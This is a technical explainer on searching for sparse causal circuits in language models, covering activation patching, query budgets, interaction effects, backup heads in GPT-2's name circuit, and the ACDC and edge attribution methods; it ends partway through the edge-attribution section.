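# Efficient search for sparse causal circuits in large language models

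## What a causal circuit is and what one query costs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. A large language model has anywhere from about a hundred to several billion parts, depending on the model and on how finely the researcher divides it. Many narrow behaviours, such as ending a sentence with the right name, depend mostly on a small share of these parts. Researchers call those parts and the connections between them a circuit. The circuit is causal if the evidence for it comes from intervention, which means changing a part while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes.

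Circuits matter for safety because they may reveal reasoning steps that never appear in a model's written answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a motive for their work in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The simplest way to search for a circuit is to intervene on each part of the model in turn, but every intervention requires running the model, so this takes far too many runs on a large model. The practical questions are how few runs are enough and how likely a search with fewer runs is to miss an important part.

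### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads from and adds its result to. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

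Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. Their outputs are added together, so a researcher can change one head without changing the others. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the width of the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The projected vector is the MLP output, and a single number in it is an output coordinate.

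Components are the units a researcher can intervene on, including heads, neurons, output coordinates and the learned features that a separately trained network, such as a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. The whole model is then a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. If the researcher also wants to know where in the prompt something happens, the same component at two token positions counts as two components.

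Researchers expect circuits to be small mostly because of earlier findings. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues traced the choice of the right name to 26 attention heads, or 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model about 70 times larger, were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement (choosing between "is" and "are", for example) almost perfectly. Both tasks are narrow and use templated sentences, which favours small circuits.

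Circuit size also depends on the choice of component. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from MLP outputs instead of neurons, the circuits were about 100 times larger. They hypothesize that single neurons have distinct roles because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas single output coordinates need not have distinct roles. Training also affects circuit size. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights held at zero and found circuits roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality. Ordinary models are therefore sparse only to a degree, and a search method's assumption that few components are causal can be wrong.

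### Activation patching

Activation patching is the standard test of a component's causal role. It needs a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a matched counterfactual prompt that does not. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the clean prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", for which the expected answer is "Jessica". Their counterfactual prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", which makes "Michael" as good an answer as "Jessica".

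1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the activation (the computed value) of each component.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record a number that measures the behaviour, the output metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with its saved counterfactual value, and let all later components recompute.
4. Subtract the metric in step 2 from the metric in step 3.

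In symbols, the effect of component *c* on the pair (*x*, *x′*) is

$$I(c; x, x') = m\big(M(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x'))\big) - m\big(M(x)\big)$$

where *M* is the model, *m* the metric, *x* the clean prompt, *x′* the counterfactual one, and the arrow stands for overwriting.

For the name task, the usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. If patching a head lowered the difference from 3.5 to 2.5, that head's effect would be −1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric for exploration because it registers partial contributions. A yes-or-no metric, such as whether the answer is correct, misses a component that shifts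 the logits substantially without changing the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations of the same model.

The prompt pair limits what patching can find. A component with the same activation on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero. In a model that processes text from left to right, this includes everything at positions before the changed word. Patching with the Michael-Ashley pair will locate the components that detect the repeated name, but not those that predict that a person's name should come next, since both prompts need them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, states that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

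One pair also shows a component's effect on only one sentence, so researchers usually average *I*(*c*; *x*, *x′*) over many pairs and take the absolute value of that average as the component's effect size. A component counts as causal if its effect size reaches a chosen effect threshold, τ. Averaging can hide effects, because positive and negative effects on different prompts cancel, and a component that responds to one particular name has little average effect over a set with many names; Kramár and colleagues saw a few such cases. A mechanism with a rare trigger could be missed in the same way, even if every measurement were exact.

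The four steps above describe noising, which puts a counterfactual value into the clean run to test whether a component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the counterfactual run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why the two disagree. Suppose a component C fires only if A and B both carry the right signal. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect because the other still carries the right signal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two measurements is an interaction effect, the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the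 others. Noising is the more common choice for ranking components, so typical searches tend to underrate redundant ones.

When a behaviour has no natural counterfactual prompt, researchers often use mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching where possible, partly because averaged or zeroed values tend to push the model further from states it reaches in normal use.

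### Counting queries and candidates

A query is one forward pass (one run of the model from input to output) with one intervention on one prompt. Patching *N* candidate components over *P* prompt pairs takes *N* × *P* queries, plus two unpatched runs per pair, which are negligible once *N* is large. Gradient methods such as attribution patching, which estimates all *N* effects at once, also need backward passes. A common rule of thumb is that one backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. Group tests rely on the fact that overwriting a thousand components in the same run takes one query, the same as overwriting one.

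Almost everything then depends on *N*, which the researcher sets by deciding what to call a component.

| Model | Component | *N* (queries for one pair) | Queries for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | attention head | 144 | 14,400 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | MLP output coordinate | 43,008 | 4.3 million |
| Chinchilla 70B | MLP neuron at one position of a 1,024-token prompt | 2.7 billion | 270 billion |

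GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a single machine can easily patch all 144. Counting each head separately at every position of a 15-token prompt would raise the number to 2,160. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons when each position of a 1,024-token prompt is counted separately. Patching them one at a time on a single prompt pair would mean running about 2.8 trillion tokens through the model, twice the 1.4 trillion it was trained on, so nobody patches every neuron in a model of that size.

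The middle row is a good running example because the search is large enough to take a lot of compute, yet it has been done in full. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) studied how Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answers sums such as "17 + 25 =". Their candidates are the coordinates of the MLP outputs. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the model as having 1,536 values per layer and 29 layers, a count that appears to include the initial embedding. That leaves 28 layers with an MLP, which gives 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 candidates.

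Sovrano and colleagues applied mean ablation while the model wrote its answer. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of sums the model originally got right that it gets wrong after the ablation. They split the prompts into two groups according to a rule about the operands or the result, took the higher of the two groups' flip rates as a coordinate's strength, and set the threshold τ at 0.2. With up to 64 prompts in each group, ablating every coordinate takes up to 5.5 million queries. Each query takes somewhat more compute than a single forward pass because an answer may run to six tokens. In the sweep they completed on correctly answered sums, *k* = 38 of the *N* = 43,008 coordinates reached the threshold, or fewer than one in a thousand, in the notation common to all these methods.

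Even that 38 is an estimate. If a coordinate truly flips 20% of answers, its flip rate measured on 64 prompts has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance partly determines which borderline coordinates pass the threshold.

### Four ways a search can go wrong

A search returns a list of components, often with an estimated effect for each. The list may omit a component whose true effect is above τ (a false negative, or miss) or include one whose true effect is below τ (a false alarm). The estimated effects may be inaccurate even when the list is right. The listed components may also fail to reproduce the behaviour together.

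Faithfulness measures the last of these. It is the share of the behaviour that survives when the researcher patches or ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues write it as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m*(*C*) is the metric with only circuit *C* left intact, *m*(*M*) is the metric for the untouched model, and *m*(∅) is the metric with every component patched. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the metric, and 0 means it does no better than patching every component. Other papers subtract *m*(*C*) from *m*(*M*) instead. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which is 87% of the model's performance. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because, as Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics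 are not Robust*, small, reasonable-looking changes in the measuring procedure often shift the result significantly.

A guarantee against one of these errors provides little assurance against the others. Returning all 43,008 coordinates avoids every miss but is useless. The 38 strong coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B are the ones that do damage when ablated individually, but keeping only those 38 intact might preserve very little arithmetic if thousands of weak coordinates also contribute. That would fit the finding of Arora and colleagues that faithful circuits in MLP outputs are large. A highly faithful circuit can still have misses. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is sufficient, so a list containing only one would be perfectly faithful but omit half the mechanism.

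The errors also differ in how many queries it takes to detect them afterwards. Suppose a screen that uses few queries returns a shortlist of 100 Qwen2-1.5B coordinates. Ablating each of the 100 on 128 prompts takes 12,800 queries, about 0.2% of the full sweep, and both exposes the false alarms and corrects the effect sizes. Kramár and colleagues call this step verification. Checking faithfulness takes 256 queries for the circuit and the empty baseline. But confirming directly that the screen missed nothing requires ablating the other 42,908 coordinates one by one, which takes about 5.5 million queries, nearly the full sweep that the screen was meant to avoid.

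When a mechanism bears on safety, a miss also does more harm than a false alarm. Sovrano and colleagues applied their method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help. In Qwen2-1.5B, they found 199 coordinates and could stop each successful jailbreak they tested by ablating at least one of them. If an engineer intervenes using an incomplete list, jailbreaks that depend only on the missing coordinates will still work. If an auditor reports that a model contains no mechanism of some kind, the report is correct only if the search didn't miss one. In either case, a false alarm wastes about a hundred queries.

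A search method should therefore guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, its list contains every component whose effect is τ or more. The failure probability α accounts for unlucky sampling of prompts or test sets, but not for the choice of components, prompts, metric and intervention type, which together define "effect". If a component acts only on prompts outside the test set, or if noising fails to reveal it because a backup takes over, its effect is below τ by definition, and a search can omit it and still meet the guarantee.

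## Exhaustive patching and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Patching every component in turn is the simplest search that can meet this guarantee. It measures each effect directly, so it works even if many components are causal. A complete sweep is easy for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. The model's circuit for choosing the right name is the most common test case for faster search methods. Researchers call the task indirect object identification because the right name is the indirect object, like Jessica in "Michael gave a drink to Jessica". Wang and colleagues found 18 of the circuit's 26 heads by sweeping over the heads several times. They found the other eight only after disabling part of the circuit, because those heads looked unimportant in the intact model. Testing more prompts would not have changed that.

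### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, which measures how one component affects another along direct routes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they put its counterfactual value into the clean run and held every other head at its clean value. The counterfactual prompts followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. They averaged each measurement over more than 200 prompt pairs.

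Patching any of three late heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, sharply lowered the logit difference (L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). These heads attend to the correct name, meaning they read mostly from its position, and copy it to the output. Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the correct name's logit, so patching them raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then repeated the sweep, this time measuring effects on the three copying heads instead of the logits, and found four heads that determine where those three attend. Further rounds traced the circuit back to the early layers.

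| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about each token to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that a name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
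| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to output the name when the name movers are missing |

To check for duplicates of the name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell by only 5%. A new sweep with the three heads still knocked out showed that other heads were now writing the correct name. Wang and colleagues kept the eight whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight attend and copy the same way the name movers do.

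They also devised a test for anything still missing. A complete circuit should respond to damage as the full model does, so removing any set *K* of its heads should leave the circuit and the model with similar logit differences. The incompleteness score is the gap between the two:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where *F* is the average logit difference, *C* the circuit and *M* the model. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps, but a greedy search for bad subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, when the intact model's logit difference is 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

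High faithfulness did not show that a circuit included all the relevant heads. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. The search also left out the MLPs. Knocking out any one of the eleven MLPs after the first did little harm, but knocking out all eleven reduced the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. Testing the MLPs one at a time would therefore miss that these eleven layers are jointly essential.

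### How many prompts a guaranteed sweep needs

Suppose that each prompt pair gives an effect between 0 and 1, as when an answer either flips or stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over *m* independently drawn pairs differs from the true mean by more than ε to at most 2exp(−2*m*ε²). A sweep makes *N* such estimates, and the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most *N* times as large (the union bound). Setting this to be no more than α and solving for *m* gives

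$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2N/\alpha)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small need 433 pairs each, or about 62,000 queries. The 43,008 MLP output coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B need 718 pairs each, or about 31 million queries. The number of components, *N*, is about 300 times larger, but the number of pairs per component depends only on the logarithm of *N*, so it rises by just two thirds. Almost all of the extra queries come from having more components to patch.

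To avoid missing components, the researcher keeps every one with an estimated effect of at least τ − ε. If all the estimates are within ε, the list contains every component with a true effect of τ or more and none with a true effect below τ − 2ε. For the threshold of 0.2 that Sovrano and colleagues used in Qwen2-1.5B, an ε of 0.1 means the list could include coordinates with no effect. Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the number of queries to about 124 million. Their sweep had at most 64 prompts in each group, for which the formula gives an error margin of about a third. This is wider than the threshold, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for the 38 coordinates they found. However, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, so the actual errors were probably much smaller.

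Logit differences have no fixed range. If effects on single prompts span *R* logits, the required number of pairs grows with *R*². With a range of 10 logits, estimating each head's effect to within 0.1 logits would take about 43,000 pairs per head. Measured effects vary much less than this, so sampling error is manageable for a model the size of GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head of that model on 1,000 prompt pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the circuit's heads were no wider than ±0.06 logits. Those intervals apply to one head at a time and would need to be about 1.8 times as wide to hold for all 144 heads together.

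### Why exact effects can still mislead

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising for each head. Let *Y*(*a*) be the output metric on the clean prompt *a*, and *Y*(*a′*) the metric on the counterfactual prompt. Patching a component *M* gives two more values, *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a′*)) for noising and *Y*(*a′*, *M*(*a*)) for denoising. Three quantities follow:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

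$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE}$$

The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the noising effect with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the component helps. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising effect. The two are related by NIE = PIE + INT, where the interaction effect (INT) is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the rest of the model switches from counterfactual to clean values. Every noising sweep therefore includes INT in its scores.

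| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 1 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head, but interaction with other heads cancels nearly all of it under noising. Noising L9H6 raises the logit difference, which makes the head appear harmful. Wang and colleagues had seen the importance of both heads because path patching held the other heads fixed, which kept those heads from compensating. Denoising, however, shows almost no effect for L5H5 and L8H6, because they pass on information about the repeated name that is useful only if later heads are also working from the clean prompt.

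The interaction arises because later layers act nonlinearly on the summed residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a bound on its size:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. Ψ is the function the rest of the model computes from the residual stream *z*, ∇²Ψ is its matrix of second derivatives (its curvature), and *P* is the region spanned by the four runs. If the later layers were linear, the curvature and the interaction would both be zero.

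The bound also implies that very similar prompts make the interaction small. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. For the name task with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But using more similar prompts can hide part of the mechanism. When the counterfactual prompt swapped the two names, the rankings agreed well (0.919), but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. The swapped prompt also contains a repeated name, so it barely tests the heads that detect repetition.

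Testing a search method on artificial models can also conceal the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small benchmark transformers, whose correct circuits are known because the models were compiled from known programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component, so a method could do well on these models and still miss redundant components in a real language model.

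Their measurements imply that an accurate sweep with τ at 0.1 logits, about 3% of the model's usual logit difference, would find 22 of the 26 circuit heads if it used the absolute value of each head's noising effect. It would miss three backup name movers and a previous token head. If it used signed effects instead, it would also miss both negative name movers, another backup name mover and L9H6.

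### From single effects to sets

Patching a set of components adds another kind of interaction, between the patched components themselves. Writing *Y*(*C*) for the metric after noising every component in a set *C*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

The cross-interaction xINT of a pair of components is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects. For a larger set, it is the part of the joint effect that no smaller subset accounts for. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms, and patching heads one at a time measures none of them.

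A positive cross-interaction between two helpful components is a sign of redundancy. In a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the metric by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. A negative cross-interaction can mean that two components work in series, so that disabling one leaves less for the other to do. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name.

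Cross-interactions can be large enough to make a bigger intervention less damaging. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, so no single score can describe their effect in both cases.

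The obvious remedy is to test sets directly, but the number of sets grows quickly. The table uses Hoeffding's bound with the same settings as before (α = 0.05, ε = 0.1, effects between 0 and 1).

| Tests | Sets of GPT-2 small heads | Queries | Sets of Qwen2-1.5B coordinates | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles | 144 | 62,000 | 43,008 | 31 million |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 6.7 million | 925 million | 1.1 trillion |
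| Triples | 487,344 | 409 million | 13 trillion | 22 quadrillion |

Testing every triple of heads would still not be enough for the name task. One triple consists of the three name movers, and knocking out those heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Seeing the full effect would require removing the eight backup heads too, and GPT-2 small has about nine quadrillion sets of eleven heads. Pooled tests need fewer queries if few components matter and their effects combine simply, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that any method guaranteed to account for all interactions needs a combinatorial or recursive search, which is intractable for current models.

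### Self-repair

The backup name movers are an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so might lead the model to develop redundant components. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely next token, counteracting the layers that raise it.

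Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, observed self-repair in several model families on ordinary training text, not just on templated sentences, though the repair was imperfect and varied a lot between prompts. They traced part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters later components. Removing one contribution can reduce the stream's norm, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally suppress a token and do so less when the head promoting that token is removed.

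*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose each other in the undamaged model, and reports that the seven heads in the name circuit that follow its proposed law are all counterweights. Ablating a head would then also reduce the opposition to it, which could be mistaken for the model repairing itself. The consequence for a search is much the same under either explanation, because a head's noising effect understates its contribution.

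Researchers can block compensation by holding later components at their clean values during the patch, a technique called witness pinning. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint effect for the name movers of 1.16 with pinning and 0.14 without it.

### Searching for backups directly

Pinning restores the scores of the main components but does not identify their backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that no score based only on each component's own behaviour in the intact model can always identify backups. Their counterexample is an output that depends on *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is the main component's signal and *b* the backup's. When *q* = 1, the backup's term is zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to it is zero. A component that plays no role would give the same measurements,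 however many prompts the researcher tried.

Their method therefore measures every candidate in two states of the model:

1. Ablate each candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate a known set of main components, *S*, and record the new output.
3. Keep *S* ablated, ablate each candidate again, and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.

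The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit shifts across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so it does not require the right answer. It takes two forward passes per candidate and prompt, plus two shared passes per prompt. With the three name movers as *S*, 141 candidates and 48 prompts require about 13,600 forward passes. A run took about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

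Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight documented backups. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best gradient-based score from the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 76%, so much of the ranking's accuracy came from comparing effects before and after the removal. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage to the model, the figure was about 40%, worse than chance.

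Many heads near the top of the ranking were still not on the documented list. The average precision (the share of documented backups among the heads ranked so far, averaged over the points where each backup appears) was 0.56. Some of the extra heads may be real backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, then froze the method's top eight heads at their intact outputs so they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight documented heads.

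The documented list is an imperfect standard. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that resemble name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Other backups do respond when the name movers are ablated. The effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

Adding the top eight heads to the circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, slightly below the documented circuit's 0.30. This score covers only the response to losing the name movers, not the subsets that Wang and colleagues' greedy search found. Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The ranking agreed in direction with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was 0.12. The selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads in all eight other models,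 but better than the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

The main limitation is that the researcher has to supply *S*. If the main components are unknown, trying each head as *S* takes as much compute as testing all pairs. Trying single heads could still provide leads, since some backups respond to the loss of one name mover. Ablating L9H9 alone increases the effect of L10H2 by 0.15, over half of the increase from ablating all three name movers.

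### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for redundancy without a known starting set. They extend the toy case of Heimersheim and Nanda by classifying the edges that lead into a component as AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an AND gate, the component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each contributes separately.

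As in the toy case, noising finds AND edges but misses OR edges, and denoising does the opposite. Both find ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions and label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. This roughly doubles the number of queries, whereas testing combinations of edges would increase it many times over.

They applied the idea to three kinds of search on GPT-2 small: greedy removal of edges, gradient estimates and learned masks. Across three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising-only circuit of the same size, so the combined circuit captured more of the redundant paths. The combined search also found more consistent circuits across random seeds. A greedy noising search keeps only one edge of an OR gate, and the search order determines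 which one, while the combined search can keep them all. In the name task, OR edges mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND edges came from heads with different functions.

However, the labels depend on the cutoffs. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges. They checked this choice on the name task by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. By their measure, mislabelling was acceptably low when the circuits were about equal in size, and they assumed the same holds in their other experiments. They acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than ordinary ones and that the contribution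 is mainly theoretical.

Three gates also cannot describe every interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed. Each pair of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had a positive cross-interaction because the negative name movers do less harm when an S-inhibition head is missing. This could be mistaken for the redundancy of an OR gate. Searching in both directions with a threshold of 0.1 logits also misses three of the circuit's 26 heads. Noising finds 22 and denoising adds L10H2, but two backup name movers and a previous token head have effects below the threshold in both directions.

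## Greedy edge removal and edge attribution with ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG

Greedy removal and gradient estimates, two of the searches that Chen and colleagues ran in both directions, look for edges instead of single components. Edges show which head passes information to which, but there are far more edges than components. Each attention head has three separate inputs, and every earlier component feeds into all three, so GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads, MLPs, input and output. To patch an edge, a researcher replaces one component's contribution to one input of a later component. All other inputs still receive the first component's normal output.

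### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to automate the rounds of patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. ACDC starts with the whole model and removes as many edges as it can:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save every activation.
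2. Take the components in order, starting at the output and working back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, switch that edge to its counterfactual value and run the clean prompts again. Edges removed earlier stay at their counterfactual values.
4. If the output changes by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

In symbols, ACDC removes the edge from *w* to *v* if

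$$D_{KL}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where *G* is the full model and *H* is what remains of it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence *D* measures how far the next-token probabilities of *H* are from those of *G*, averaged over the prompts. It is zero if they are identical.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In the year-range task (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", for example), ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges. All 68 were in the known circuit, and together they covered its five component types. In the name task, ACDC found none of the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, and found them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it patched in counterfactual values but recovered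 the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

Each test needs a new forward pass for every prompt, so a full ACDC run on GPT-2 small with 100 prompt pairs takes up to 3.2 million queries, compared with 14,400 for patching each head. The run can take fewer because a component with no remaining outgoing edges can't affect the output, so the edges into it don't need testing. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Llama 3 8B has 1.6 million edges between heads and MLPs. If the components were the 43,008 output coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B, there would be about 890 million pairs in different layers to test.

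### What the greedy order can get wrong

As with the OR gates that Chen and colleagues studied, the search order determines which of several redundant edges ACDC keeps. It can also determine how many. Suppose a behaviour can travel through either a single edge A or a chain of 100 edges that must all be intact. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the chain still works. Every edge in the chain is then essential, so the search returns 100 edges when one would have been enough. The chain could be any length, so no general bound relates the size of an ACDC circuit to the size of the smallest faithful one.

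If ACDC tests the chain first, it returns only A, which is the smallest possible circuit but omits 100 edges of a working mechanism. Conmy and colleagues used a fixed order, from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower ones. They report one case in which the order of a component's incoming edges affected the results.

Small losses can also add up. Each removal may increase the divergence by almost τ, so after *r* removals the total is only guaranteed to be below *r*τ. With τ = 0.01 and 32,000 removals, that limit is 320. For a model that is certain of its answer, even a divergence of 3 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of only 5%.

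These accumulated losses might explain some of the missing negative heads. Removing a negative head from the intact model changes the output. But if earlier removals have already lowered the correct name's logit, removing a negative head raises it again, which moves the output back towards the original and so passes ACDC's test. ACDC can therefore remove an edge whose effect in the intact model is well above τ, so the threshold doesn't guarantee that ACDC keeps every edge with a large effect.

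### Scoring every edge from one backward pass

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge without patching any of them. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score the edge from *u* to *v* as

$$\hat I(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right|_{x}$$

Here *z*<sub>*u*</sub> and *z′*<sub>*u*</sub> are the outputs of *u* on the clean and counterfactual prompts, *a*<sub>*v*</sub> is the input to *v*, and *m* is the output metric. The gradient measures how *m* changes with *a*<sub>*v*</sub> at the clean prompt *x*. Multiplying it by the change in *u*'s output predicts the effect of patching the edge, assuming *m* changes linearly.

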